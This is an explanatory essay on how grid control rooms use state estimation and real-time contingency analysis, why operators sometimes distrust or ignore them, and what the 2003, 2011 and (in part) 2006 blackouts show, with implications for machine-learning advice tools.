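# Why grid operators distrust real-time contingency analysis and state estimation, and what this suggests for machine-learning advice

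## How a control room predicts the next failure

A transmission grid is the network of high-voltage lines, transformers and substations that carries power from generators to towns and factories. Parts of it fail regularly, and control room operators have to keep the rest working, with the help of two programs. State estimation estimates the voltages and flows across the grid by fitting a model to imperfect field measurements. Real-time contingency analysis (RTCA) starts from that estimate and computes what would overload if one more line, transformer or generator went out of service.

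Control rooms have used such programs for decades, and operators have sometimes doubted the results, ignored them or had to manage without them. That history matters more now that developers hope to give operators machine-learning advice. *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024), a report from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, describes operators as sceptical of new technology and as demanding extreme consistency and accuracy from it. Understanding that scepticism requires knowing what the existing software does and what operators must do to use it.

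### The people and the limits they work to

Anderson and colleagues picture a mid-sized control room where a lead operator, a second operator and a shift supervisor work in front of a wall-sized diagram of the system, with contingency results on separate screens. Little of their work is automated. They switch equipment by remote control or send a field crew in a truck to turn a crank, and they settle many matters with other control rooms by phone. American operators generally come from line and substation crews, or from running reactors and shipboard power in the navy. The engineers who study the grid with mathematical models often have advanced degrees, and operators usually call one of them when a computed result makes no sense.

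A transmission operator (TOP) is the organisation that runs a particular set of lines and substations. It switches the equipment, keeps voltages in range and sets the limits for its own system. A reliability coordinator (RC) watches a whole region and can order TOPs to act. It needs that authority because one company's overload may start on a neighbour's lines, where the company cannot see it. Anderson and colleagues count 18 RCs and 180 TOPs in North America. RC West, an arm of the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), is one of the larger RCs. It oversees 40 TOPs and 24 balancing authorities, the bodies that match generation to demand, according to CAISO's *RC West* page.

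Operators work to system operating limits (SOLs). An SOL can be a thermal rating, a voltage limit or a stability limit, and any of these can be the most restrictive at a given moment. Thermal ratings exist because current heats a line, which makes the metal stretch and the line sag towards whatever is underneath it. Owners therefore give each line a normal rating, which it can carry continuously, and a higher emergency rating, which it can carry for a limited time. Exceeding some SOLs could set off cascading outages across a region. North American rules call these interconnection reliability operating limits (IROLs), and operators treat them with much more urgency.

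Operators must run the grid so that it would stay within its limits after the loss of any single element, a rule called N-1 security. A possible loss of this kind is called a contingency. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the official inquiry into the largest North American blackout, explains the reasoning. Electricity moves at close to the speed of light, and operators have no affordable way of steering most of it. When a line trips, its power shifts to other lines before anyone can respond, so those lines must already have enough spare capacity to carry it.

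What N-1 requires also changes each time a line is lost. Operators must then work out which further loss would be worst and readjust the system to survive it; the policy in force in 2003 gave them 30 minutes. A grid can go from secure to insecure within a minute while every light stays on and every flow stays within its rating. Ordinary meters don't show this change, so someone has to calculate whether the grid is still secure.

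### From field measurements to a list of violations

The calculation begins with SCADA, the system that collects readings from field equipment and sends commands back to it. Even a small or mid-sized transmission operator receives thousands of measurements every few seconds. These include quantities, such as the megawatts on a line, and positions, such as whether a breaker is open or closed.

A program called a topology processor turns the breaker positions into a map of what connects to what. A substation may be one electrical point or two, depending on which of its breakers are open, so the program has to redraw the map as equipment switches in and out. If a reported breaker position is wrong, the map is wrong too, and the error carries into every later step.

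Next comes the state estimator. Its unknowns are the size and phase angle of the voltage at every point on the map. Once those are known, the laws of circuits give the flow on every line, including lines without a working meter. The trouble is that real measurements disagree with one another. One end of a line may report 400 megawatts leaving while the other end reports 380 arriving, when losses could account for only five. The standard method looks for the single set of voltages that fits all the readings best. Call that set x, the readings zᵢ, and the values the readings ought to have under x, hᵢ(x). The estimator then minimises

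Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

where σᵢ is the expected error of each meter, so that accurate meters count for more. The equations are not linear, so the program guesses, corrects the guess and repeats until the corrections become negligible. Sometimes they never do, and the run ends without a usable answer. When it does end well, the leftover mismatches are informative. In the usual check, which Berthier and Bobba, in *State Estimation and Contingency Analysis of the Power Grid in a Cyber-Adversarial Environment*, set out, a total mismatch above a threshold is a sign of bad data.

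RTCA starts from the finished state estimate. It removes the first element on a list, solves for the resulting flows and voltages, compares them with the limits, then puts the element back and moves on to the next. Solving each case in full is the most accurate method and the slowest. Faster approximations leave out reactive power, the part of alternating current that sustains voltage, so they give no information about voltages. Even the full solution shows only where the grid would settle, not the swings on the way there, and it generally does not go on to trip the lines it has found overloaded.

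Time limits how many outages the list can include. A grid of 1,000 lines has 1,000 possible single-line outages but, as Berthier and Bobba point out, 499,500 possible pairs. Engineers therefore add only the combinations they find credible, such as two lines on the same towers. Under CAISO's *System Operating Limits Methodology for the Operations Horizon* (2025), some combinations count as credible only while a visible condition, such as a brush fire near the lines, makes them more likely.

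The list is still long. Anderson and colleagues put it at over 9,000 contingencies for a territory the size of the Western Interconnection, the grid that covers the western United States and Canada. The slides for CAISO's *RC West Oversight Committee Public Session* (2020) give a similar number, about 8,400 per run for RC West alone, of which an average of nine failed to solve. Most control rooms run the whole cycle about every five minutes. North American rules require an assessment only every 30 minutes, so the shorter interval leaves time to repair the model if a run fails.

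The operator sees a much shorter list of pairs, each showing an element that might be lost and the percentage of its limit that another element would then reach. In the scheme that Anderson and colleagues describe, a contingency is "harmful" if it would push something past 100 per cent of its rating or outside its voltage limits, and "potentially harmful" from 95 per cent. If the list is empty, the operator does nothing and waits for the next run.

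When contingency analysis predicts a problem, the operator first checks whether the result is right. CAISO's *Mitigating SOL and IROL Exceedances* (2024), the procedure for RC West's operators, has them check the quality of the state estimate behind the result and whether the contingency is defined correctly. They also check whether a remedial action scheme (automatic equipment that trips generation or switches lines in set conditions) would deal with the problem. They can rerun the case in a separate study program or ask an engineer to. Then they call the transmission operator and ask whether its own software shows the same thing. If the two results disagree, both sides operate to the more restrictive one.

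Operators are expected to doubt the results of real-time contingency analysis (RTCA). The same procedure lets them treat a violation that appears in a single five-minute run as momentary, since they would not normally have had time to validate it. But if two calculations disagree and operators can't resolve the difference, they must use the more pessimistic one. A validated violation immediately counts as exceeding a system operating limit (SOL), although nothing has failed yet and perhaps nothing will.

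### Two lines at 70 per cent

Anderson and colleagues give an example, from a training simulator with an invented grid, of an operator checking their own estimate against the computed result. Three parallel lines join Seattle to Renton, but one is already out of service. The operator sees from the display that the other two are each carrying about 70 per cent of their thermal limit. If one of them tripped, the other would have to carry both loads, or about 140 per cent of its limit. It would then trip as well, and a cascade could follow. The operator checks the RTCA screen, which shows a predicted overload of 34.8 per cent, or 134.8 per cent of the limit.

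The report gives no reason for the gap of about five points, but the physics supplies one. As the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force explained, power divides among all the connected paths between two places, with more of it taking the paths of lower impedance (the opposition a path offers to alternating current). When one Seattle–Renton line opens, most of its load moves to the line beside it. Some goes the long way round, through other substations. A simple formula captures this:

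new loading = 70 + d × 70

Here d, which engineers call the line outage distribution factor, is the fraction of the lost flow that the surviving line picks up. The mental estimate assumes that d is 1. The computed answer implies that d is about 0.93, so about 7 per cent of the lost flow has taken another route. The 0.93 is rough because the operator reads "about 70" from the thickness of a coloured bar. Two lines at 67.4 per cent would give 134.8 with no rerouting, so rounding may explain some or all of the gap.

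The difference hardly matters here, since an operator would respond the same way to 140 and 134.8 per cent. It would matter a great deal on a grid with stronger side routes. If both lines are at 70 per cent and one fails, the other stays within its limit as long as d is below about 0.43. If d were 0.4, the remaining line would be at 98 per cent, and an operator who had added 70 to 70 would spend money preventing an overload that would not happen.

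An experienced operator has a feel for these fractions in the grid's usual arrangement, but d depends on which other lines are in service. Taking out a line fifty miles away for maintenance may remove the side route, which makes the operator's estimate of d wrong with nothing on the local display to show it. Operators can nearly always say which way an action will push a voltage or a flow. Anderson and colleagues say it is very difficult to estimate how far it will push when the grid is in an unusual state, and they argue that control rooms need accurate numerical tools for this reason.

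The operator formed a view first and then used the software to confirm it. Anderson and colleagues take this to be typical. They draw on the psychologist Gary Klein's studies of firefighters, who recognise a situation from past ones, think of a single response, imagine carrying it out, and go with it unless they see it failing. Grid operators do much the same, but supplement the mental simulation with RTCA. They therefore usually have an expectation about a computed result before they see it.

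### What it costs to act on a warning

Suppose the operator accepts the prediction of 134.8 per cent. For the grid to be N-1 secure again, losing one line must load the other to no more than 100 per cent. With the same d, the operator has to reduce the load on both lines from 70 per cent to about 52 per cent, which means moving roughly a quarter of the power off two lines that are currently well within their ratings.

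Anderson and colleagues sort the available actions by cost, and operators try the free ones first. They can switch capacitors or reactors to raise or lower voltage, adjust the voltage settings of generators, or switch a line in or out to reroute power. A switching action that relieves one contingency may worsen another, so the operator has to test it against the other contingencies on the list.

If that fails, the operator changes which generators run. Lowering output at the Seattle end and raising it near Renton would relieve both lines. Any change costs more, because the market or the utility had already chosen the cheapest combination of plants. If the plant that backs down was producing at $20 a megawatt-hour and its replacement costs $60, shifting 200 megawatts costs an extra $8,000 an hour. Starting a plant, curtailing wind and solar farms, and rescheduling trades with neighbouring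 areas cost roughly as much. The last resort is load shedding, which means cutting off customers.

The order varies from place to place. CAISO lists twelve steps for RC West and puts redispatch through the electricity market first, before switching lines. Returning equipment from planned maintenance is fifth, which in the Seattle example might mean putting the third line back, and shedding firm load is last.

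If a TOP cannot clear an ordinary predicted overload in time, CAISO will accept a plan for what the TOP would do after the contingency, including load shedding. The plan must be quick enough to work, and the RC and everyone affected must agree to it. CAISO does not allow this where the limit is an IROL or a stability limit, or where the loss could lead to cascading. In those cases the operators have 30 minutes to fix the problem, and they must cut customers off before anything has failed if nothing else will fix it.

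That happened in Ohio in June 2022. The RC had issued a hot-weather alert and cancelled 22 planned maintenance outages before violent storms arrived during record heat and heavy demand. The storms took out dozens of lines. The TOP and the RC then ran what Anderson and colleagues describe as an n−5 contingency analysis, and based on the results they called for 500 megawatts of load shedding to prevent a cascade. The two control rooms stayed on the phone throughout, comparing line ratings and choosing the substations where cutting load would help most. Anderson and colleagues count the episode as a success, and it probably was one. But the operators cut customers' power to prevent a predicted cascade, so nobody can know whether it would have happened otherwise.

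## What counts as distrust, and what only looks like it

After a blackout, investigators can often establish that a control room had a warning, or could have had one, and did nothing, but it is harder to establish why. The log looks much the same whether an operator never opened the contingency display or read it and thought it was nonsense, though only the second operator distrusted the software.

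### Trust, use and the difference between them

The distinction between trust and use comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable to a bad one. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named trust, mental workload and risk as influences on use, and warned that interactions among these influences and large differences between people make use hard to predict. An operator may trust RTCA but be too busy to look at it, or may distrust it but follow it anyway, as CAISO's procedure requires when two calculations disagree and the more pessimistic one looks wrong.

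Misuse is unknowingly relying on automation in circumstances it cannot handle. Lee and See's example is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped, as some paper mill operators did with automated controllers. In a grid control room, misuse would be taking an empty violation list as proof of security when the model is missing a line, and disuse would be dismissing a correct prediction of an overload.

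Both words imply a judgement about the tool. If most of a program's predictions are wrong, an operator is right to ignore them, and "disuse" is the wrong word. The useful standard is calibrated trust, which means trust that matches what the tool can do. If seven in ten of a program's predicted overloads are real, an operator who expects about seven in ten is calibrated. One who expects nearly all to be real trusts the program too much, and one who expects two in ten trusts it too little. The right level of trust can also vary across a single screen. An operator might sensibly believe results for the middle of the company's own network and doubt those near the border, where the model is less detailed.

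Research on grid operators sometimes does not separate attitude from behaviour. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) uses "distrust" to mean disuse and "overtrust" to mean misuse. These definitions make it impossible to ask whether an operator rejected a tool for some reason other than distrust, which is the question that comes up most often in the grid record.

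The human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished two responses to warning systems: compliance, which is acting when a tool gives a warning, and reliance, which is holding back when it gives none. (Lee and See use "reliance" more loosely, for depending on automation at all.) An operator complies with RTCA by moving power off the Seattle–Renton lines because of a predicted overload, and relies on it by waiting for the next run when its list of warnings is empty.

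False violations give operators a reason to stop acting on RTCA's warnings, while missed violations give them a reason to stop assuming the grid is secure when RTCA reports none. Suppose a model leaves out one remedial action scheme, so that RTCA reports the same false overload every afternoon but has never missed a real one. An operator could reasonably ignore that warning and still trust RTCA when it lists no violations. The claim that operators distrust RTCA is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether they doubt the violations it reports or its ability to catch real ones.

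### Five operators who do nothing

Suppose that at each of five utilities, line B would go to 115 per cent of its limit if line A tripped now, and none of the operators acts.

Operators can fail to act on a potential overload for reasons other than distrust of contingency analysis. One small utility never bought the software, so its operator sees on the SCADA display that both lines are within their ratings and has no reason to act. At another utility, the state estimator stopped solving forty minutes ago. Real-time contingency analysis (RTCA) has had no starting point since then, and the results on the screen date from before the trouble began. At a third, RTCA ran properly but listed the overload on its third page, below several dozen voltage violations, while the operator was on the phone about a storm.

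The operator at the fourth utility reads the prediction, remembers that the model leaves out a scheme that would trip a generator and relieve line B, and decides that the 115 per cent is wrong. The operator at the last utility believes the prediction completely, but the procedure is to wait. The company and its reliability coordinator have already agreed to shed load if line A trips, as CAISO allows for ordinary overloads.

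Only the operator who thought the number was wrong distrusted the program, whether or not that judgment was right. If the scheme was out of service that day, the prediction was good and the operator was wrong to distrust it.

The distinction matters because these cases need different remedies. Of the other four utilities, the first needs to buy the software, the second to repair it, the third to redesign the display, and the fourth to reconsider its policy if the policy is a bad one. Persuading their operators to trust RTCA more would not help.

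A result is harder to classify when it goes unseen because the operator disbelieved earlier ones. An operator used to open the contingency display after every run, but stopped after months in which most of the violations it showed were false. One night the display contains a correct prediction, which the operator never sees. The log would record an unseen result, and a designer might propose a clearer layout, which would do little for someone who doesn't open the display. The case belongs with distrust because earlier disbelief is why the operator didn't look, even though the operator had no opinion about that night's prediction.

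To tell distrust from workload in a real case, an investigator needs evidence from before the incident. If the operator opened the display less often as false violations accumulated, distrust is the likely cause. If the operator still opened it on quiet shifts but neglected it on busy ones, workload is more likely. Asking the operator afterwards is a weak check, because someone who has just missed a real warning has a motive to say the tool was never reliable. Distrust that began as a fair judgement can also outlast the fault that caused it, because an operator who no longer looks at the display cannot discover that the engineers have fixed the model.

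Better records of what operators look at would help. *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) describes work at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in which researchers record which displays operators open after a simulated event, and in what order. Such records would show whether an operator had the result in view, but only in a simulator, where trainees know they are being assessed.

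### What operators have told researchers

The most direct evidence comes from Whitely, Isenmonger and Eto (2013), in *Perspectives on Real-Time Grid Operating Technologies to Manage Reliability*. They interviewed operators, engineers and managers at 11 organisations in the Western Interconnection to find out why some control rooms had still not adopted practices that investigators recommended after the 2003 blackout. Another large blackout had struck the south-west in 2011.

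Whitely and colleagues found that some operators did not use the state estimator and real-time contingency analysis (RTCA) because they believed the results gave no useful guidance. If the modelling is imperfect, the researchers write, the results are "worthless and ignored". The operators said that the network model had known errors, especially in how it represented remedial action schemes. It also had the wrong connections in places, partly because it assumes that a switch without telemetry is closed unless someone enters otherwise. Live data from neighbouring grids was missing or hard to get. When an operator knew that a scheme was in service and that RTCA left it out, the operator went back to direct measurements on the SCADA display.

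This is distrust in the strict sense, and it is rather discriminating. These operators could name the error. They also switched to another computer display that they considered more dependable, so a general dislike of computers is an unlikely explanation.

Other attitudes in the same interviews only resemble distrust of the software. One small transmission group would install a network model and the tools that need it if forced to, but didn't see much use for them because its grid had few possible configurations and its operators knew them all well. They doubted that they needed the results, not that the results would be right. Some companies distrusted one another rather than the software. They withheld live data because they feared that others would exploit it in the market or use it against them in disputes. Withheld data leaves gaps in the neighbours' models, which may eventually give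 operators there a good reason to doubt RTCA.

Whitely and colleagues acknowledge that their interviews have serious limits. The 11 organisations were not a representative sample, and two ran generators rather than transmission lines. The interviewees spoke on condition that their remarks would not be attributed, and the researchers did not verify what they said. The researchers report that operators "sometimes" did without the tools, but not how many operators did so or how often.

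A much larger study had come out five years earlier. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid reliability rules, set up a task force on control room software after the 2003 blackout. After three years of fact-finding, NERC published its *Real-Time Tools Survey Analysis and Recommendations, Final Report* (2008). NERC called the underlying survey the most comprehensive ever conducted of the industry's practices, and cited the report in support of new standards in its *Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2016).

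The task force wanted to determine the minimum tools a control room needs and the best practices. Whitely and colleagues summarise its answer as five tools: telemetry, a topology processor, alarms, a state estimator and contingency analysis, with performance measures to verify that the last two work. Their summary contains no figure for how far operators believed the results. NERC's *RTBPSSG Meeting Notes* (2009) conclude from the survey that larger organisations were "already doing this". This is some evidence of adoption but very weak evidence of trust, because a utility can own a state estimator and count as already doing it even if its operators never look at the output.

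In the third piece of evidence, Anderson and colleagues (2024) compare the outlooks of the engineers who study the grid and the operators who run it.

| | Engineers | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Way of thinking | Abstract, analytical, deterministic | Physical, holistic, drawn from experience |
| Main concern | Efficiency and optimal results | Safety, awareness of the system, quick response |
| Equipment | Treat components of the same rating as identical | Treat each component as unique, down to its sound, vibration and temperature |
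| Operating cost | Minimise it | Keep the grid reliable whatever it costs |
| New tools | Appreciate novelty | Sceptical; demand extreme consistency, availability, reliability and accuracy |
| Decisions | Follow precise numerical results | Follow experience, procedures and conversations with other people |

The row on equipment suggests that operators may have doubts that better software might not remove. A model may assign the same limit to two transformers of the same rating. An operator who knows that one of them runs hot has reason to question the computed margin, even when all the software works as designed.

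Anderson and colleagues credit the comparison to earlier research and give no sample or counts, so it can't show how common either type of person is. It also concerns new technology, while operators already depend heavily on RTCA, which is decades old. The two attitudes are compatible if trust has separate layers, as Wenskovitch and colleagues explain. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, situational trust depends on the circumstances, and learned trust comes from experience with a particular system. The comparison is mostly about dispositional trust, whereas the western operators who ignored RTCA because of a missing scheme had learned their distrust.

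Work since 2020 has added little about operators' attitudes. In 2021 NERC and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the American regulator, reviewed practice at nine reliability coordinators and transmission operators. The slides *Real-time Assessments* (Calhoun and Thiry, 2021) list "confidence in tools/technology" among the topics of the visits but give no figures for it. FERC described the review as focusing on how control rooms assess the grid after losing data or tools, so it is more relevant to software failure than to operators' distrust of software.

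Wenskovitch and colleagues built a trust questionnaire that asks operators to rate qualities such as reliability, technical competence and understandability from one to five. They tried it on one pilot participant, who was using an experimental machine-learning tool. Fallon reports on training sessions with operators from four utilities, in which the trainer scored how well the operators understood the state of the grid. Those scores measure awareness, and an operator can score highly while distrusting the software.

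NASPI (2016), a survey of state estimation by the North American SynchroPhasor Initiative, an industry group, asked companies which kinds of estimator they had deployed. That should be easier to report than whether operators believe the estimators' results, but the survey received 46 usable responses and, by its own account, too many "I don't know" answers.

This evidence only weakly supports a general claim about grid operators. The interviews are good evidence that some western operators ignored RTCA around 2013 for specific reasons. They aren't enough to estimate how widespread the practice was or to tell whether it has declined since.

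### Four explanations and who holds them

The operators in the western interviews mostly blamed the tools, and official accounts partly support this view. In explaining the loss of awareness in 2003, NERC cited incomplete sets of tools and a failure to supply the analysis programs with correct data. Simonelli (2025), in a presentation for the Electric Power Research Institute, listed data on protection and remedial action schemes as still difficult to get in usable formats and to keep synchronised across study tools. If poor tools are the main cause, operators are largely right to disbelieve them, and that disbelief should fade as the models improve.

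Researchers at PNNL put more weight on training and culture. Wenskovitch and colleagues write that control room culture tends to stifle innovation. *Naturalistic Decision Making in Power Grid Operations*, a 2008 study by Frank Greitzer and Robin Podmore, sought ways to speed up operators' learning and test tools in a realistic simulator. *Tri-Cities lab believes its pilot-like mock scenarios could help avoid blackouts*, an article in the Spokane Journal of Business, reports that operators responded to compromised data in widely varying ways, which the researchers took as a reason for more rigorous training. PNNL thought its own new research centre could improve such training, according to the article. That interest is no reason to reject the finding, but the varied responses could also come from varied company procedures, and they don't show that anyone distrusted a sound result.

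Displays may be to blame, because operators can't believe or disbelieve a result they haven't noticed. NERC called the need for better wide-area visualisation "a recurrent theme in blackout investigations". Fallon's sessions also revealed problems with managing alarms, which got worse when operators rotated between workstations. The suggested remedies were uniform terminology and help files linked to each alarm.

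Money also affects how accurate the models are. The NERC study group that met in 2009 noted that many smaller organisations lacked the staff and expertise to keep models up to date. Whitely and colleagues trace the bad models they heard about to managers who did not give the work priority or resources. In one case, a large organisation was supposed to delay a new project until the next update of its network model. The update cycle took several months, and waiting would have meant large fines under a power-purchase contract. Management let the project start, and the real-time analysis was wrong until the update arrived. Any operator who distrusted RTCA in the meantime was right to, because a commercial decision had left the model out of date.

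The explanations can therefore all be true of one control room, but they lead to different predictions. If culture were the main obstacle, operators should resist RTCA even where it works well. Whitely and colleagues found the reverse at several larger companies, which had both reliable procedures for updating the model and operations staff who valued the results. I would count that in favour of the operators' own explanation if those companies did not differ from the rest in other ways. They had more engineers, and their systems were too big for anyone to know by heart, so their operators needed the software more. Whitely and colleagues also suggest that a younger, more engineering-minded workforce helps a company to adopt such tools. A fairer test would follow a single control room before and after its engineers repaired the model, and record whether the operators began opening the display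 again.

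## Three blackouts as test cases

Investigators of large blackouts reconstruct the preceding hours almost minute by minute. They can usually establish whether a control room had a working contingency analysis, whether anyone looked at the results and what the operators did next, so their findings are a useful check on what operators tell researchers in interviews. Three inquiries examined these points in detail after the North American blackout of 14 August 2003, the blackout in the American south-west and northern Mexico on 8 September 2011, and the break-up of the continental European grid on 4 November 2006.

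In each case a grid had stopped being N-1 secure and nobody corrected it in time. The official accounts mostly describe problems other than operators disbelieving their computers.

### 2003: an estimator that stopped twice

The 2003 blackout began a few minutes after 4 p.m. in northern Ohio, on the network of the utility FirstEnergy, and spread across parts of eight states and Ontario, an area with about 50 million people. Either FirstEnergy or its reliability coordinator, the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), could in principle have calculated that afternoon that FirstEnergy's grid might not survive the next failure.

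MISO normally ran its state estimator every five minutes and its real-time contingency analysis less often. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that at about 12:15 the estimator produced a solution that disagreed with the measurements by more than the acceptable margin. An analyst traced the error to a 230-kilovolt line between Bloomington and Denois Creek, which was out of service in the field but in service in the model. MISO's systems were supposed to pass each line's status to the estimator automatically, but nobody had yet set up the link for this line. After the status was corrected, the analyst obtained a good state estimate at 13:00 and a good contingency analysis at 13:07.

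While working on the fault, the analyst had turned off the trigger that starts the estimator every five minutes, then forgot to turn it back on and went to lunch.

MISO discovered the mistake at about 14:40 and restored the trigger, but the estimator failed again. This time the likely cause was the Stuart–Atlanta line in southern Ohio, which had touched a tree and tripped at 14:02. The line was in the territory of another reliability coordinator, PJM, and MISO's estimator had no automatic link to its status either. At 15:09 an engineer told the MISO operator that this line seemed to be the problem, but the operator replied, wrongly, that it was in service. The engineer then spent about twenty minutes trying to make the estimator solve with the line in the model, until the operator phoned PJM and learned that the line had tripped. RTCA solved at 15:41. Both programs were back in full automatic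 operation by 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade started.

The Stuart–Atlanta line had no significant effect on flows or voltages in FirstEnergy's area. It mattered only because the model represented it incorrectly, which kept MISO from seeing trouble elsewhere.

The successful run at 13:07 came too early to help. At 13:31 Eastlake 5, a 597-megawatt generator on Lake Erie, tripped, and FirstEnergy had to import more power. At 15:05 FirstEnergy lost a 345-kilovolt line between Harding and Chamberlin. Investigators later simulated the grid at that moment and found that some further failures would have pushed other lines past their emergency ratings. When they put Eastlake 5 back into the simulation, all of those overloads disappeared. So MISO's software was out of action when there were serious risks for it to detect. By the time RTCA solved again, FirstEnergy's smaller 138-kilovolt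 lines had been failing for two minutes.

MISO's software had stopped working, so greater trust in its results couldn't have helped the operators. MISO regarded both programs as still under development and "not fully mature", which hints at low expectations and may help explain why nobody noticed for an hour and a half that the estimator had stopped. It should have run about 18 times in that period, and people who depended on the results would probably have missed them sooner. But the Task Force did not draw that connection, and a busy afternoon could also explain the delay. If MISO's staff did expect little of the tools, they had good reason, since missing links to two lines had disabled the estimator twice in one day.

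In the exchange at 15:09, the engineer correctly read the estimator's results as evidence that the Stuart–Atlanta line was open. The evidence was rather good, because the estimator could not reconcile the measured flows with a model in which the line was closed. The operator believed otherwise, and the operator's belief prevailed for twenty minutes. Nothing in the official account indicates that the operator was rejecting the software's evidence as such, rather than relying on old information about one line.

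FirstEnergy had a simpler reason for not using contingency analysis, which is that it did not routinely run such studies. It did not run one after losing Eastlake 5, or after losing the Harding–Chamberlin line (partly because its operators didn't know the line had gone out). In 2003 many control rooms did without real-time contingency analysis, and some had no state estimator. FirstEnergy was therefore more like a utility that had never bought the software than one whose operators read a result and decided it was wrong.

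FirstEnergy's operators trusted their computers too much that day. Their alarm software failed shortly after 14:14. Over the next forty minutes the main server that ran it failed, and then the backup. For more than an hour nobody in the control room realised this, although the company's computer staff knew of the failures and were working on them. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility, AEP, phoned to say that one of FirstEnergy's 345-kilovolt lines had tripped and reconnected. FirstEnergy had no alarm or log entry for it. The Task Force found that the operators used their outdated information to discount what others were telling them about growing problems.

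The operators trusted the alarm system too much, which is a failure of reliance rather than compliance. They took the absence of alarms as a sign that nothing was wrong, and the system had no way to alert them that its alarms had failed.

### 2011: a correct warning on an unopened page

On 8 September 2011 about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and Baja California lost power, including everyone in San Diego. The blackout took 11 minutes to unfold. A technician at an Arizona substation wrote the time of a completed step on the wrong line of a checklist, skipped two steps as a result, and caused a fault that tripped a 500-kilovolt line running west towards San Diego. The line had tripped before, most recently in July, without causing a cascade.

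This time some of its power moved onto the smaller network of the Imperial Irrigation District (IID), a utility between the two main routes into San Diego. Two transformers in IID's Coachella Valley substation overloaded at once, and both disconnected within 40 seconds. A third transformer, at Ramon, disconnected about four minutes later, and the cascade continued.

Forty-four minutes before the Arizona line tripped, IID's RTCA had flagged that losing one of the two Coachella Valley transformers would load the other to about 139 per cent of its normal rating. The figures for each transformer, in megavolt-amperes (MVA, a measure of total electrical loading), were as follows.

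| | MVA | Share of normal rating |
|---|---|---|
| Loading shortly before the Arizona line tripped | about 125 | 83% |
| Normal rating | 150 | 100% |
| Emergency rating | 165 | 110% |
| Setting at which protection disconnects it | 190.5 | 127% |
| Predicted loading if the other transformer failed | 208.5 | 139% |

An ordinary overload gives operators some time to act, because metal heats up slowly. This one would not have, because losing one transformer was predicted to load the other beyond the point at which automatic protection would disconnect it too.

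The operator never saw IID's software predict an overload. The software made no sound and opened no window. It coloured the result on a page that operators had to call up, and they did not keep the RTCA display open. After the blackout, IID changed both arrangements, or began to. The obvious remedy for an unseen result seems to be a better display.

But the official inquiry also found that on multiple days that summer, RTCA had shown that losing one Coachella Valley transformer would overload the other, and IID had never reduced the loading in advance. Its practice was to start extra generators only if the first transformer actually failed. On most of those days, that would have left just enough time to save the second. On at least two days, the loading was too high for that. Neither transformer failed on the first of these, but the second was 8 September, the day of the blackout. The inquiry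 found no indication that IID would have acted beforehand even if its operator had read the warning.

So IID had two separate reasons for inaction, and removing the first might have achieved nothing, because an alarm would have alerted the operator to a problem that the company had decided to deal with only after it occurred.

The plan for dealing with it afterwards was too slow. IID's study for the day showed that losing both Coachella Valley transformers would disconnect the one at Ramon and overload a line to San Diego, and that the overload would set off an automatic scheme that trips generation. IID planned to start gas turbines in response. The fastest needed about ten minutes to reach full output, but Ramon was lost four minutes after the Coachella Valley pair. IID's operator conceded after the blackout that there would have been "very little time", if any, to save Ramon. CAISO's present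 procedure would rule out a plan this slow.

There is a further complication. RTCA had predicted the consequences of losing a transformer, whereas the event that started the cascade was the loss of a line in Arizona, which IID's model did not represent properly. Would acting on the warning have helped against a different failure? Some rough arithmetic suggests that it would. Suppose the survivor's loading rises and falls in proportion to what the two transformers carry beforehand. To keep the survivor below its trip setting, each could then carry at most

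83 × 127 / 139 ≈ 76 per cent

of its normal rating. When the Arizona line tripped, both transformers jumped from about 83 to 130 per cent, a rise of 47 points. The same rise from 76 would have brought them to 123 per cent, just under the setting of 127. If IID had aimed to keep the survivor within its emergency rating, which is the more usual standard, the starting point would have been about 66 per cent and the result about 113.

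These numbers are approximate, partly because the prediction of 139 per cent was 44 minutes older than the loading of 83 per cent. They are consistent with the inquiry's conclusion that IID might have avoided losing both transformers if it had acted on the warning. IID could have acted on it without foreseeing the fault in Arizona.

IID's operators may have learned not to bother with the display after months of similar warnings, none of them followed by a failure, which would be similar to distrust. The inquiry offers no evidence for or against this. It does establish that the company's practice was to prepare a response to the overload, which would make no sense if its operators thought the overload was fictitious.

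At the Lower Colorado office of the Western Area Power Administration (WALC), a neighbouring transmission operator, the state estimator had stopped solving at 13:59, almost an hour and a half before the Arizona line tripped. RTCA couldn't run without an estimate, so WALC didn't know that several possible failures would have put its system outside its limits. The reliability coordinator's own RTCA showed those violations, but WALC hadn't told the coordinator or its neighbours that it had lost its analysis, so the coordinator had no reason to think WALC needed to be told. As at MISO, the software had failed, but here the coordinator had the missing results and WALC would have got them with a phone call.

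Arizona Public Service, which operated the 500-kilovolt line, owned both programs, but neither was working, and its operators used a manual of cases studied in advance. They told the coordinator that the line would be back within minutes, but the outage had made the difference in phase angle between the line's two ends too large to reconnect it safely.

Workload was the problem at the reliability coordinator. Each of its two offices had two operators on shift. One watched the grid in real time, and the other monitored the expected results of further failures from a study desk. As alarms and phone calls multiplied, the study operator left that work to help the real-time operator. The real-time operator noticed the Coachella Valley transformers trip, but was concentrating on when the Arizona line would return. An engineer was available to run some studies only because it was afternoon, as none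 would have been on duty at night.

RTCA's model gave the Coachella Valley transformers half the impedance that the planning model did. It would have been reasonable for anyone at the coordinator to doubt RTCA's figures for those transformers, but nobody seems to have done so.

### 2006: security judged by experience

The European disturbance started when a shipyard on the river Ems in north-west Germany asked E.ON Netz to switch off its 380-kilovolt line between Conneforde and Diele. The yard needed to move the newly built cruise ship *Norwegian Pearl* to the North Sea, and the ship was too tall to pass safely under the line while it was live. E.ON Netz had switched the line off for ships 14 times since 1995.

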